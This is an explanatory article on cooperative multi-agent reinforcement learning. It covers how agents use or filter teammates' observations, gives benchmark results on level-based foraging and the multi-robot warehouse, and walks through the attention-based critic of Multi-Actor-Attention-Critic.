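# How cooperative agents learn which of their teammates' information to use: learned filters and attention in multi-agent reinforcement learning

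## Why a team that sees only part of the world must choose what to share

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that makes decisions, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time in one environment. In the cooperative form, they all earn the same reward. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (Kontogiannis, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2025) lists robot teams, wireless networks, air traffic management and search and rescue among its applications.

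In most cooperative multi-agent settings, no agent observes everything that matters. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (Amoh, Parker and Marrero, 2026) gives the example of several specialists treating one intensive-care patient. Each specialist follows their own readings, but the drugs one orders interact with the treatment another has chosen, so they need to share information. Sharing everything would add little, because most of a neurologist's readings at any given time don't change the cardiologist's decision. Much research therefore studies agents that learn which of their teammates' information to use while they learn how to act.

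### The model and its vocabulary

Researchers usually state the problem as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) gives the standard definition. The world is in some state that no agent sees directly. All the agents choose their actions at the same time. The state then changes, with probabilities that depend on the old state and on everyone's actions. The team receives one reward, and each agent receives its own observation, a list of numbers called features that usually reveals only part of the new state.

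A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. In a Dec-POMDP, its input is the agent's own observation history, which includes what the agent has observed, and usually also what it has done, since the start. A robot that passed a shelf two steps ago and has since turned away can still know where the shelf is if it remembers what it saw. Amato notes that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history. In practice, a recurrent neural network usually provides this memory by updating an internal summary at every step.

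The team's objective is then

$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]\quad\text{where agent } i \text{ draws its action from } \pi_i(\cdot\mid h_i^t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the team's reward at step $t$, $\pi_i$ is the policy of agent $i$, and $h_i^t$ is that agent's history at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sum inside the brackets is the return, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the randomness in the environment and in the agents' choices. The condition on the right makes the problem hard because each policy may depend only on its own agent's history, so the agents must coordinate without knowing what the others know.

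Many methods split the learning between two neural networks. The actor turns an agent's history into probabilities for its possible actions. The critic estimates the return the team can expect from the present situation. After each step, training compares the critic's estimate with the reward received plus the critic's estimate for the next step. Training makes the action just taken more probable if the result was better than estimated, and less probable if it was worse. It also uses this difference to correct the critic.

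The critic does not choose actions, so it can use information that the agents will lack when they act. Using such a critic is the main form of centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), in which agents may use one another's information while they learn but only their own when they act. Training typically runs in a simulator, where one program already has every agent's observations. Amato remarks that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined CTDE. He counts as CTDE any method that learns using information or coordination that the agents lack when they act.

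### Three ways in for teammates' information

Teammates' information can enter such a system at three places.

- The critic, during training. It takes in the whole team's observations and so judges each situation with more knowledge than any single actor has. When training ends, the designers discard it.
- A prediction target, during training. Each agent learns to reconstruct its teammates' observations from its own. The teammates' real observations serve as the answer key, and the actor uses the agent's guess. Once the team acts for real, the answer key is gone but the agent can still guess.
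- The actor, while the team acts. Agents send one another messages, and a message can be anything from a raw observation to a list of numbers that a network has learned to produce. Each actor then chooses from its own history plus whatever has reached it.

Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge (2026) make a similar distinction in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication*. They call the pooling of observations during training implicit communication, because nobody specifies the messages, and use "explicit" only for messages that agents learn to exchange.

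Messages that arrive while the team acts can raise the best return that the Dec-POMDP allows. A better critic or a good prediction target may help a team find a good policy sooner, or find one it would otherwise have missed, but it cannot raise that best return, because each actor still has only its own history to go on when the team acts. Kontogiannis and colleagues prove this limit for their own method of inferring what teammates see, showing that the best value a team can reach with inferred beliefs equals the best value of the original problem.

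### One food, two agents

In level-based foraging, a grid game, agents must combine their levels to pick up food. A small case can be solved by hand. Two agents, A and B, each have level 1. A food item of level 2 is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the agents can load it only if both go to its side. Loading it earns the team a reward of 1, and any other outcome earns 0. Only A sees where the food is. Neither agent sees the other move, and they get one try.

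A should go to the food, but B doesn't know which side it is on. If B goes left with probability $q$, the expected return is $\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q) = 0.5$ for any $q$. A can't raise this by acting differently, because the team succeeds only when B is on the food's side, and B's choice is independent of where the food is. If A sends B one bit, "left" or "right", and B follows it, the return is 1.

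Suppose A also sends B nine other yes/no readings, such as whether there is a wall behind A or whether a lamp is on. B already chooses correctly every time without them, so they don't improve its choices.

The same example shows the limits of sharing information only in training. Suppose B always goes left. Without the food's side, the critic's best estimate is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 on every try. A critic that receives the side correctly estimates 1 or 0 each time, so chance no longer adds noise to the updates of B's actor. This makes training steadier, but B still averages 0.5. Training B to predict A's reading does not help either, because B's own observation holds no clue to the food's side and B can only guess. Kontogiannis and colleagues allow for this in their definition of a non-informative feature, which covers both irrelevance to the agent's future rewards and the impossibility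 of inferring the feature from the agent's own observation. The food's side is highly relevant to B's rewards, but B cannot infer it.

Amoh and colleagues offer a way to put a number on what a message is worth. For a message $m_i$ from agent $i$ to agent $j$ they define

$$\Delta Q_j(m_i)=\max_a Q_j(o_j,m_i,a)-\max_a Q_j(o_j,\varnothing,a),$$

where $Q_j$ is the return that agent $j$ can expect after action $a$, given its observation $o_j$ and the message, and $\varnothing$ is an empty message. The bit "left or right" scores $1-0.5=0.5$. Each of the nine other readings scores $0.5-0.5=0$, however much it tells B about A's surroundings. Compare a message that training shapes so that B can reconstruct all of A's readings. If the ten readings are equally uncertain, the food's side counts for a tenth of that goal, no more than the lamp.

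But the measure scores messages one at a time, so it can miss messages that are useful only in combination. Suppose the food lies left whenever a reading from A matches a reading from a third agent, and right whenever they differ. Either reading alone leaves B at 0.5 and scores zero, while the two together are worth 0.5.

A message can also be worthless because it is redundant. *Scalable Multi-Agent Offline Reinforcement Learning and the Role of Information* (2025) studies teams that learn from recorded data, and bounds the error from leaving out some teammates' states. The bound is the conditional mutual information between the learning target and the omitted states, which measures how much information those states add about the target once the learner has the rest. It is small when the omitted states are irrelevant or repeat what the learner already has. If a third agent reported the food's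 side after A had done so, B could ignore that report without losing any information.

### More information cannot lower the best return

In principle, a team loses nothing by sharing everything, because a policy can ignore any input it receives. The team can still act in every way it could before, so its best possible policy cannot be worse.

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, prove that when messages are free, a team that shares every observation and makes the best use of them does at least as well as it would under any other arrangement. In another arrangement, agents might keep silent, send only part of what they observe, or even lie. If every agent sends its full observation instead, each can work out from the complete record, step by step, which messages the other arrangement would have produced and what it would itself have known at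 each point. It can then act exactly as it would have under that arrangement, so the team can always match its return.

Later papers support this. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) proves that shortening the delay before teammates' observations arrive cannot lower the optimal value. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) shows that when two teams compete, more information still cannot hurt the team that receives it.

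Pynadath and Tambe's proof assumes that messages carry no penalty and arrive at once and without error, and that the agents remember everything and share a correct model of the world. Real robots communicating by radio meet few of these conditions. Even where all of them hold, the theorem covers only the best policy that exists, not how long a learner needs to find it.

The same paper also shows that free communication puts the search for an optimal team policy in an easier complexity class. Without communication, the problem is NEXP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. With free communication it is PSPACE-complete, in the much easier class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Full sharing makes the team something like a single agent with many sensors, so there is no need to reason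 about what each teammate does not know. However, these results measure effort relative to the length of the problem's full description, which already lists the probability of every combination of observations. A learning agent has no such list and has to encounter the combinations one by one, so the results do not show that its search becomes easier.

Amato's count of possible policies shows how much larger the search becomes when agents can use each other's histories. Suppose there are four agents, each with four actions and five possible observations, and histories last ten steps. If each agent acts only on its own history, the number of joint policies has about 23.5 million digits. If each can act on everyone's histories, the number has about $2.2\times10^{28}$ digits. The larger set includes every policy in the smaller one, so the best possible return cannot fall, but the learner has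 to find a good policy among many more candidates.

### Why it can slow learning all the same

The food example shows how useless information adds to what B must learn. Suppose B is a tabular learner, the simplest kind, which keeps one row for each possible input and learns each row separately. If its only input is the bit "left or right", B has 2 rows to learn. Adding nine useless bits raises that to $2^{10}=1{,}024$ rows, and the correct answer is "left" in half of them.

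Suppose that A already goes to the food every time, so B needs only one try at each row to learn which side is correct. If B receives one bit, it has 2 rows and needs three tries on average to visit both. If it receives ten bits, it has 1,024 equally likely rows and needs about 7,700 tries on average to visit them all. After 100 tries, B almost always succeeds with one bit, but with ten bits it has visited about 9 per cent of its rows and can expect a return of about 0.55. It would eventually reach 1 in either case. If two teammates each sent ten such readings, B would have over a million rows, and in a longer game, where B must also remember earlier messages, the number of rows multiplies again at every step.

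The ten-bit learner in this toy case never does worse than a B that receives no information. In larger tasks, sharing can lower performance. Kontogiannis and colleagues cite earlier work in which this happened when the policy was given the full state.

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form of the count. If the state has $d$ features with $S$ possible values each, the experience that a tabular learner needs grows with $S^d$. If only $k$ features matter and the learner knows which, it grows with $S^k$. The food example is the case $S=2$, $d=10$, $k=1$. The paper's main result is an algorithm, ExoRL, that learns which features matter, and the experience it needs depends on $S^k$ and on the logarithm of $d$. With $S=2$, going from 10 features to 20 increases the full table from about a thousand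 rows to about a million, while the base-2 logarithm of $d$ increases from 3.3 to 4.3.

That is probably the best theoretical case for learning what to filter out, but it does not transfer directly to teams. The proof covers one agent in a finite world and assumes that the useless features evolve independently of what the agent does. Teammates' observations often violate that assumption. For instance, a teammate may change position in response to the agent's last move.

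Neural networks reduce this problem because they do not treat inputs as unrelated rows. What a network learns about the food under one setting of the lamp largely carries over to the other, and training can shrink the weights on inputs that do not matter. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, measured how much this helps a single agent. They added useless sensor readings to simulated bodies that had a modest number of genuine ones, leaving the task unchanged. They trained a standard actor-critic algorithm for 300,000 steps, with five runs per setting. The table gives the average return.

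| Task (genuine readings) | Genuine readings only | 6 useless added | 50 useless added | 100 useless added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking figure (24) | 785 | 857 | 902 | 414 |
| Running cheetah (17) | 472 | 508 | 113 | 63 |
| Reaching arm (6) | 925 | 748 | 12 | 8 |

The networks coped with a few useless inputs but failed when there were many, and the ratio of useless to genuine readings predicted the point of failure better than the number of useless ones did. The table cannot show whether the steep drop came from the number of useless readings or from how deceptive they were, because the six added readings only changed on their own, while the sets of 50 and 100 also included readings that imitated genuine ones or drifted during the episode. Liu and colleagues think that large enough policies could learn to ignore the extra inputs, and they attribute the failure to the limited training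 budget.

Their experiments also show that selecting readings badly can be worse than not selecting at all. When they kept only the readings with the strongest statistical link to the agent's actions, the return fell from 113 to 38 for the cheetah with 50 useless readings, and from 902 to 129 for the walking figure. Their own method, which makes the agent act at random for a while and keeps the readings that change in response, gave that cheetah a return of 479. Yet in the food example this test would discard the one bit that matters, because nothing B does can move the food. The value of a reading depends on the task, and the agent's own influence over a teammate's information is a poor guide to it.

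Amato reports that a version of MAPPO, the most widely used algorithm with a centralised critic, could outperform the standard versions when people gave the critic only hand-picked inputs relevant to the task. He adds that choosing these inputs by hand is often difficult, which is the reason to have the agents learn to do it.

### Filters, gates and attention weights

A filter is any learned device that weights or blocks teammates' information. A gate is a filter that lets one piece of information through or blocks it, using either a number between 0 and 1 or a yes-or-no decision. Attention weights are numbers that add up to 1 across teammates. A network computes each teammate's weight from how well that teammate's information matches the agent's current state.

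With one gate for each of A's ten readings, B could shut nine and be back to two inputs that matter. Attention over teammates would not help here, because A is B's only teammate and gets a weight of 1 whatever it sends. With more teammates, the weights can favour one over another, but they still add up to 1 even when no teammate has anything useful to report.

In *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wittner (2026) reviewed 29 publications and found that attention handles the redundancy and noise of full sharing well. But attention must compute a relevance score for every pair of agents, both in training and whenever the team acts, which makes large teams harder to run. Wittner found no method that was best for every problem.

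The filter must also be learned from the same rewards as everything else. A gate that starts out closed to the food's side keeps B at 0.5 and hides the one correlation, between A's readings and the team's success, that would have led training to open it.

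## What agents see in level-based foraging and the multi-robot warehouse

The food example, in which only A knows which side the food is on, is a simplified version of level-based foraging (LBF). Researchers use LBF and the multi-robot warehouse (RWARE) as standard tests for cooperative agents that see only part of their environment. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) released open-source simulators for both and ran nine algorithms on them. Rewards are rare in both tasks. The simulators run quickly, taking one to three seconds per 10,000 steps in LBF and four to eight in RWARE on a personal computer.

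### The rules of level-based foraging

In level-based foraging, each episode starts with agents and food items at random places on a square grid. Each agent and each item has a level. At every step, all agents choose at the same time among six actions: stay, move one square north, south, east or west, or load an item in a neighbouring square. Loading succeeds, and the item disappears from the grid, if the levels of all the agents loading it in that step add up to at least the item's level. A level-2 agent can take a level-2 item alone, but it can take a level-3 item only if another agent loads it in the same step. The episode ends when the food is gone or time runs out, often after 50 steps.

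A task's name gives its settings. In 2s-11x11-3p-2f, the grid has 11 by 11 squares, with three agents (p for players) and two food items. The "2s" means that agents can see two squares away, so each sees the 5-by-5 area centred on itself. If the name has no such part, every agent sees the whole grid. Some papers put the sight range last, as in 10x10-3p-3f-2s. The ending "c" or "coop" means that every item needs the whole team. Papoudakis and colleagues advise using this version with at most four agents, presumably because an item has only four neighbouring squares.

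An agent's observation is a list of triplets (x, y, level), one for each food item and then one for each agent. The task 2s-11x11-3p-2f has five triplets, so each agent receives 15 numbers. Anything out of sight appears as (−1, −1, 0), as does food the team has already collected. Coordinates start at (0, 0) in the bottom-left square of the agent's field of view, so an agent with a sight of two always appears at (2, 2) in its own observation when it is away from the walls.

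When a group loads an item of level $F$, agent $i$ with level $\ell_i$ earns

$$r^i=\frac{F\cdot \ell_i}{\left(\sum_{\text{all items}}F_k\right)\left(\sum_{\text{loading agents}}\ell_j\right)}.$$

Suppose agents of levels 1 and 2 load a level-3 item, and the levels of all the food in the episode add up to 4. The weaker agent earns $3\cdot1/(4\cdot3)=0.25$ and the stronger one $3\cdot2/(4\cdot3)=0.5$. In the cooperative form of the game, the team's reward is the sum, 0.75. The agents' levels cancel out of that sum, which is always the item's level divided by the total food level. Loading the remaining level-1 item adds 0.25, so a team that clears the grid gets a return of 1. The return is thus the share of the food, weighted by level, that the team collects within the time limit. A team that clears the grid in 49 steps gets the same return as one that clears it in 10.

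### The rules of the warehouse

In the multi-robot warehouse, robots carry shelves from storage to goal squares at the bottom of a grid. Shelves stand in groups of 16, two wide and eight long. The tiny warehouse is 11 by 11 squares and has three groups, or 48 shelves. The small one is 11 by 20 squares and has 96 shelves.

At any time, a fixed number of shelves are requested. A robot can turn left, turn right, move one square forward, load or unload a shelf, or do nothing. It loads a shelf while standing on the shelf's square. Bringing a requested shelf to a goal square earns the team a reward of 1, and the simulator immediately requests another shelf at random. The robot must then return the delivered shelf to an empty storage square before it can fetch another. An episode lasts 500 steps. Two robots cannot share a square, so if several try to enter the same one, the simulator lets only one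 move, giving priority to one that is blocking others.

In the task name tiny-4ag-hard, "4ag" means four robots, and "hard" means half as many requests as robots, which is two here. Tasks labeled "easy" have twice as many requests as robots, and tasks with neither label have equal numbers of requests and robots.

Each robot sees only the 3-by-3 square around itself. Its observation has 71 numbers:

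| Numbers | Content |
|---|---|
| 3 | the robot's own x and y on the grid, and whether it is carrying a shelf |
| 4 | the direction it faces |
| 1 | whether it stands on a path, where it may not put down a shelf |
| 9 × 7 | for each of the nine squares: whether a robot is there, the direction that robot faces (4 numbers), whether a shelf is there, and whether that shelf is on request |

Papoudakis and colleagues say that robots also observe a list of requests, but the observation vector they describe does not include one. A robot with this vector learns that a shelf is requested only when it is next to the shelf or on the same square.

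### What a teammate may know

In level-based foraging with limited sight, an agent lacks several things that a teammate may have:

- the place and level of food outside its own field of view;
- the positions and levels of distant teammates, which determine who could help with a heavy item and how long to wait for them;
- whether an item it cannot see is far away or already gone, since both look the same in its observation.

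In the warehouse, the missing information is different:

- which distant shelves are on request. In tiny-2ag-hard this is one shelf out of 48, and a robot sees at most 9 of the 121 squares at a time;
- where other robots are. Two robots can enter an aisle from opposite ends and notice each other only when they almost touch;
- whether a neighbouring robot is carrying a shelf, because the numbers for a neighbour include its direction but not its load.

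In both environments, an agent's observation does not include its teammates' next actions, so two robots can set off for the same shelf even if each knows everything the other sees.

Warehouse robots also have more information to filter out than foraging agents. Under full sharing in 2s-11x11-3p-2f, each agent receives 30 numbers on top of its own 15. In a warehouse with four robots, each receives 213 on top of its own 71, and most of them describe empty squares or shelves that nobody has requested.

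### Does full sharing raise the return?

Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2022), in *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a method that predicts teammates' observations when messages fail to arrive, so they needed tasks in which sharing observations helps. To find them, they first compared agents that used only their own observations with agents that received every teammate's observation, both in training and when acting. All agents had recurrent networks.

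The experiments used four algorithms. In IQL, each agent learns the values of its own actions independently of the others. QMIX also gives each agent its own action values, but trains them together through a network that combines them into a value for the team. In IPPO, each agent has an actor and its own critic, and MAPPO replaces that critic with a centralised one.

The task was 2s-15x15-2p-2f-coop, in which two agents must load both items together. The table gives average returns over three training runs, first in the original game and then in two versions that Santos and colleagues modified.

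| Algorithm | Original 15x15: none | Full sharing | Modified 8x8: none | Full sharing | Modified 15x15: none | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| QMIX | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| IPPO | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| MAPPO | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

In the original game, full sharing made almost no difference, which Santos and colleagues attribute to the relative coordinates. Suppose A stands on square (3, 3) of the grid and sees food on square (5, 2). Its field of view begins at (1, 1), so its observation gives the food as (4, 1). B, standing at (12, 11), receives these numbers but cannot use them, because it does not know where A's field of view begins or even its own position. If the two can see each other, B can work out the offset between their fields of view, but then the fields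 overlap and A's observation gives B less new information.

Santos and colleagues therefore replaced the agents' relative positions with their positions on the grid and left the food's coordinates relative. B can now read that A is at (3, 3) and that B itself is at (12, 11). A's field of view begins two squares to the left of A and two below it, at (1, 1), so the food is at (1 + 4, 1 + 1) = (5, 2), and B has to go seven squares left and nine down. With this change, sharing raised the return on the large grid by 0.09 to 0.13 for all four algorithms, and the confidence intervals with and without sharing did not overlap for any of them.

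That is good evidence that teammates' observations can help in this game, but the gain is moderate. The new coordinates also helped agents without sharing, raising IQL from 0.16 to 0.38 and QMIX from 0.31 to 0.55. If the two sets of runs are otherwise comparable, giving agents their own coordinates helped more than full sharing for every algorithm except IPPO.

On the modified 8x8 grid, sharing observations again made no difference. Santos and colleagues suspect that the grid is small enough for agents to manage alone. A 5x5 view covers 39 per cent of it, against 11 per cent of the 15x15 grid. That explanation fits IQL and QMIX, which already collect nearly everything, but it does not explain why IPPO and MAPPO stay at half the possible return even with full information. In the original game on a grid of the same size, Papoudakis and colleagues got returns of 0.78 with IPPO and 0.85 with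 MAPPO without sharing between actors. Differences in training can thus matter far more than shared observations, and a comparison between conditions means little unless both use the same training.

Santos and colleagues did not test the warehouse. The obstacle they found in level-based foraging should not arise there, because a robot's observation includes its own position on the grid, which a teammate could use to work out where a requested shelf stands. The nearest evidence concerns information that only the critic receives. Papoudakis and colleagues compared pairs of algorithms that differ only in whether the critic uses one agent's history or the state of the whole environment. With four robots, using the whole state raised average deliveries from 31.8 (IPPO) to 49.4 (MAPPO) in the tiny warehouse and from 19.8 to 27.0 in the small one. With two robots, the scores were 20.2 and 21.2.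 They attribute this to four robots getting stuck in the narrow passages, which two rarely do. That is plausible, but they did not measure how often robots were blocked.

### Scores of the standard algorithms

In the 2020 benchmark, MAA2C scored at least 0.87 on all seven level-based foraging tasks after 20 million steps. MAA2C has a critic for the whole team, like MAPPO, but uses each batch of experience for only one update. On most of the seven tasks, every agent saw the whole grid. None of the algorithms tested learned another version of the game, in which three or more agents must all load food together.

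In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) tested eleven algorithms in which the agents do not communicate, using harder tasks. They trained for 10 million steps in level-based foraging and 40 million in the warehouse, with five runs per setting. The table shows four of the algorithms, including QPLEX, a more flexible relative of QMIX. Its second column, calculated from the task names, gives the largest share of the grid that one agent can see.

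| Task | In view, at most | QMIX | QPLEX | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s-8x8-3p-2f | 39% | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 2s-9x9-3p-2f | 31% | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 2s-12x12-2p-2f | 17% | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 4s-11x11-3p-2f | 67% | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 7s-20x20-5p-3f | 56% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 8s-25x25-8p-5f | 46% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 7s-30x30-7p-4f | 25% | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

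Agents that see more of the grid do not necessarily score higher. In 4s-11x11-3p-2f an agent can see up to two thirds of the grid, yet only QMIX, out of eleven algorithms, scored above zero. In 2s-12x12-2p-2f an agent sees a sixth of the grid, and all four algorithms in the table collected most of the food. The likely reason is that more agents have to load an item at once in the first task. Papadopoulos and colleagues write that all agents must take the food simultaneously. That cannot be true for teams of five or more, because at most four agents fit around an item, but it is probably why the task with three agents is hard. Three agents that act at random seldom load the same item in the same step, even if they can see it, so they almost never receive the reward they would learn from.

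Results varied widely between runs. QPLEX scored 0.60 ± 0.49 on 2s-9x9-3p-2f, so some runs must have done well while others failed. If a new method does better on such a task in only a few runs, the difference may be due to chance.

The next table gives average returns in the warehouse, where the return is the number of deliveries. The scores with standard requests come from the 2020 benchmark, and the scores on the hard tasks come from the 2025 benchmark.

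| Warehouse | MAA2C, standard | MAPPO, standard | MAA2C, hard | MAPPO, hard | Best of eleven, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, 2 robots | 8.4 | 21.2 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 6.6 (EOI) |
| Tiny, 4 robots | 32.5 | 49.4 | 6.9 | 17.1 | 27.9 (MAT-DEC) |
| Small, 4 robots | 10.3 | 27.0 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9.7 (HAPPO) |

The hard tasks have half as many requests, so a lower score on them doesn't mean the algorithms performed worse. QMIX, which did well on some of the foraging tasks, delivered almost nothing in either benchmark. Papoudakis and colleagues suspect that large networks that take every agent's observations and actions as input need more frequent rewards than the warehouse gives. QPLEX later made 11.7 deliveries in tiny-4ag-hard, so not every algorithm in QMIX's family has this problem.

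No algorithm did best on every task. MAA2C was the most reliable on the large foraging grids but weak in the warehouse. MAT-DEC, which uses a transformer (a network built on attention), had the best average in tiny-4ag-hard (±19.7) but scored 0.00 in small-4ag-hard. The open challenges listed by Papadopoulos and colleagues include the foraging tasks with a large grid, three agents and two items, and the hard warehouse tasks on larger grids.

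### What the average return hides

Two teams with the same return can work together very differently. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) recorded what happened during episodes. For level-based foraging, they counted a load event whenever at least one agent next to an item tried to load it. The failed-load rate is the share of load events in which the combined level of the agents loading was too low for the item. A synchronisation failure is a failed load in which the agents next to the item had a high enough combined level, but not all of them tried to load it. The paper also measures throughput, the number of items collected per step.

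The table shows the game on an 8x8 grid with two agents that must load both items together.

| View | Algorithm | Return | Failed-load rate | Synchronisation failures | Items per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | MAPPO | 0.984 | 0.532 | 0.034 | 0.167 |
| Whole grid | IQL | 0.994 | 0.188 | 0.004 | 0.194 |
| Two squares | MAPPO | 0.981 | 0.505 | 0.060 | 0.120 |
| Two squares | IQL | 0.990 | 0.242 | 0.009 | 0.146 |
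| Two squares | QMIX | 0.593 | 0.330 | 0.044 | 0.075 |

MAPPO and IQL did equally well on return, but about half of MAPPO's load events failed, compared with a fifth to a quarter of IQL's, and IQL collected food faster. In most of MAPPO's failures, the agents at the item lacked the levels to load it, rather than failing to synchronise. Every item in this task needs both agents, so usually one agent had tried to load before its teammate arrived. Seeing the whole grid did not reduce these attempts, which suggests that missing information did not cause them. IQL had the fewest failures even though its agents use no information from teammates, even in training.

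With the whole grid in sight, both teams collected over 30 per cent more items per step, although their returns rose by less than 0.01. A full view contains everything about the food and the agents that a teammate could pass on, so this difference is a rough upper limit on what sharing observations could add on that grid. The test by Santos and colleagues on their modified 8x8 grid would have missed a gain in speed. IQL and QMIX scored about 0.98 there without sharing, so the return had almost no room to improve.

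A single process measure can also be misleading. QMIX failed less often than MAPPO when agents saw two squares, but it collected far less food. In the warehouse, Cardei and colleagues measured congestion by the share of forward moves that left the robot on the same square. In the small warehouse with four robots, this share was 0.16 per cent for MAPPO and 2.27 per cent for IPPO, but MAPPO's robots made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, against 2.7 for IPPO.

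Both numbers are far below the 27.0 and 19.8 that Papoudakis and colleagues reported for MAPPO and IPPO in a small warehouse with four robots after the same 40 million steps. The 2020 benchmark tuned each algorithm's settings for the warehouse, while Cardei and colleagues kept the defaults, which probably explains much of the gap. The two algorithms also rank in the opposite order. The advantage of a critic that sees the whole team may therefore appear only after careful tuning, and that advantage is the best evidence that teammates' information matters in the warehouse. The low congestion may also not hold for teams that deliver more, since a team that makes 27 deliveries in 500 steps has many more loaded robots in the aisles than one that makes three.

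## Attention weights in the critic during training

Under full sharing, each robot in a four-robot warehouse has to take in 213 extra numbers at every step. A centralised critic takes in the same numbers, but only during training, so filtering the critic's inputs is the least disruptive way to use a filter. The actors still choose actions from their own histories and send no messages. If the filter blocks something useful, the actors get poorer guidance while they learn but keep all their own inputs.

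The simplest centralised critic has no filter. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced MADDPG, an algorithm in which each agent has its own critic, which takes in the observations and actions of all agents, joined into one list. Doubling the team doubles both the length of the list and the number of critics. With four warehouse robots, each critic would take in 284 observation numbers per step, for a total of 1,136 across the four critics. With eight robots, the total would be 4,544.

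### How Multi-Actor-Attention-Critic weighs teammates

*Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal and Sha, 2018) replaced the joined list with a weighted sum. Its algorithm, Multi-Actor-Attention-Critic (MAAC), computes the value of agent $i$'s action in five steps.

1. A small network turns each agent's observation and action into an encoding, $e_j=g_j(o_j,a_j)$.
2. One matrix, $W_q$, turns agent $i$'s encoding into a query, and another, $W_k$, turns each teammate's encoding into a key. The score is large when query and key point in similar directions:

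$$s_{ij}=\frac{(W_k e_j)^\top (W_q e_i)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and the key.

3. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(s_{ik})}.$$

4. A third matrix, $V$, and a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ turn each teammate's encoding into a value, $v_j=\sigma(Ve_j)$. The critic adds these up by weight: $x_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}v_j$.
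5. A final network computes the expected return from agent $i$'s own encoding and this sum, $Q_i(o,a)=f_i(e_i,x_i)$.

If agent $i$ has three teammates with scores of 3, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so $x_i$ consists almost entirely of the first teammate's value. If all three scores are equal, each teammate gets a weight of one third. The length of $x_i$ doesn't depend on the number of teammates. MAAC computes several such sums in parallel, each with its own matrices, so different sums can give the most weight to different teammates.

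All agents share the three matrices, so the experience of each agent helps to train them. The critics learn together by minimising

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_i(o,a)-y_i)^2\big],\qquad y_i=r_i+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar Q_i(o',a')-\beta\log\bar\pi_i(a'_i\mid o'_i)\big].$$

Here $o'$ and $a'$ are the next observations and actions, and $\bar Q_i$ and $\bar\pi_i$ are slowly updated copies of the critic and the policy. The term with $\beta$ comes from the underlying algorithm, soft actor-critic, and encourages exploration by rewarding unpredictable actions. The attention weights have no training target of their own, and a teammate's weight rises when giving that teammate more influence makes the prediction of the return more accurate.

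The actor's update uses the advantage of the chosen action over the agent's average action, with the teammates' actions held fixed:

$$A_i(o,a)=Q_i(o,a)-\sum_{a'_i}\pi_i(a'_i\mid o_i)\,Q_i\big(o,(a'_i,a_{\setminus i})\big),$$

where $a_{\setminus i}$ stands for the teammates' actions. To compute the sum in one pass, MAAC leaves agent $i$'s action out of its encoding, and the final network outputs one value for every possible action. In the food example, suppose the food is on the left, A goes left, and B chooses each side half the time. B's average value is 0.5, so going left has an advantage of 0.5 and going right −0.5. If A goes to the wrong side, both of B's actions are worth 0 and both advantages are 0, so B's actor doesn't change because of A's mistake.

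### What the learned weights added

Iqbal and Sha built two tasks with eight agents each. In Cooperative Treasure Collection, six agents are hunters, which pick up coloured treasure and bring it to the bank of the same colour. The other two agents are the banks. All agents see one another's positions, and they share the reward for deposits. In Rover-Tower, four rovers that cannot see their surroundings must reach their destinations. At the start of each episode, the simulator pairs each rover at random with one of four towers, which sees the rover and its destination and can send the rover one of five signals. Each pair has its own reward, which is lower the farther the rover is from its destination.

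The comparison included MADDPG and COMA, which uses one centralised critic for all agents. Both appeared in their original form and in a version rebuilt on soft actor-critic. The comparison also included DDPG, in which each agent learns separately, and a version of MAAC that weights every teammate equally. Each method had about the same total number of parameters and was trained six times.

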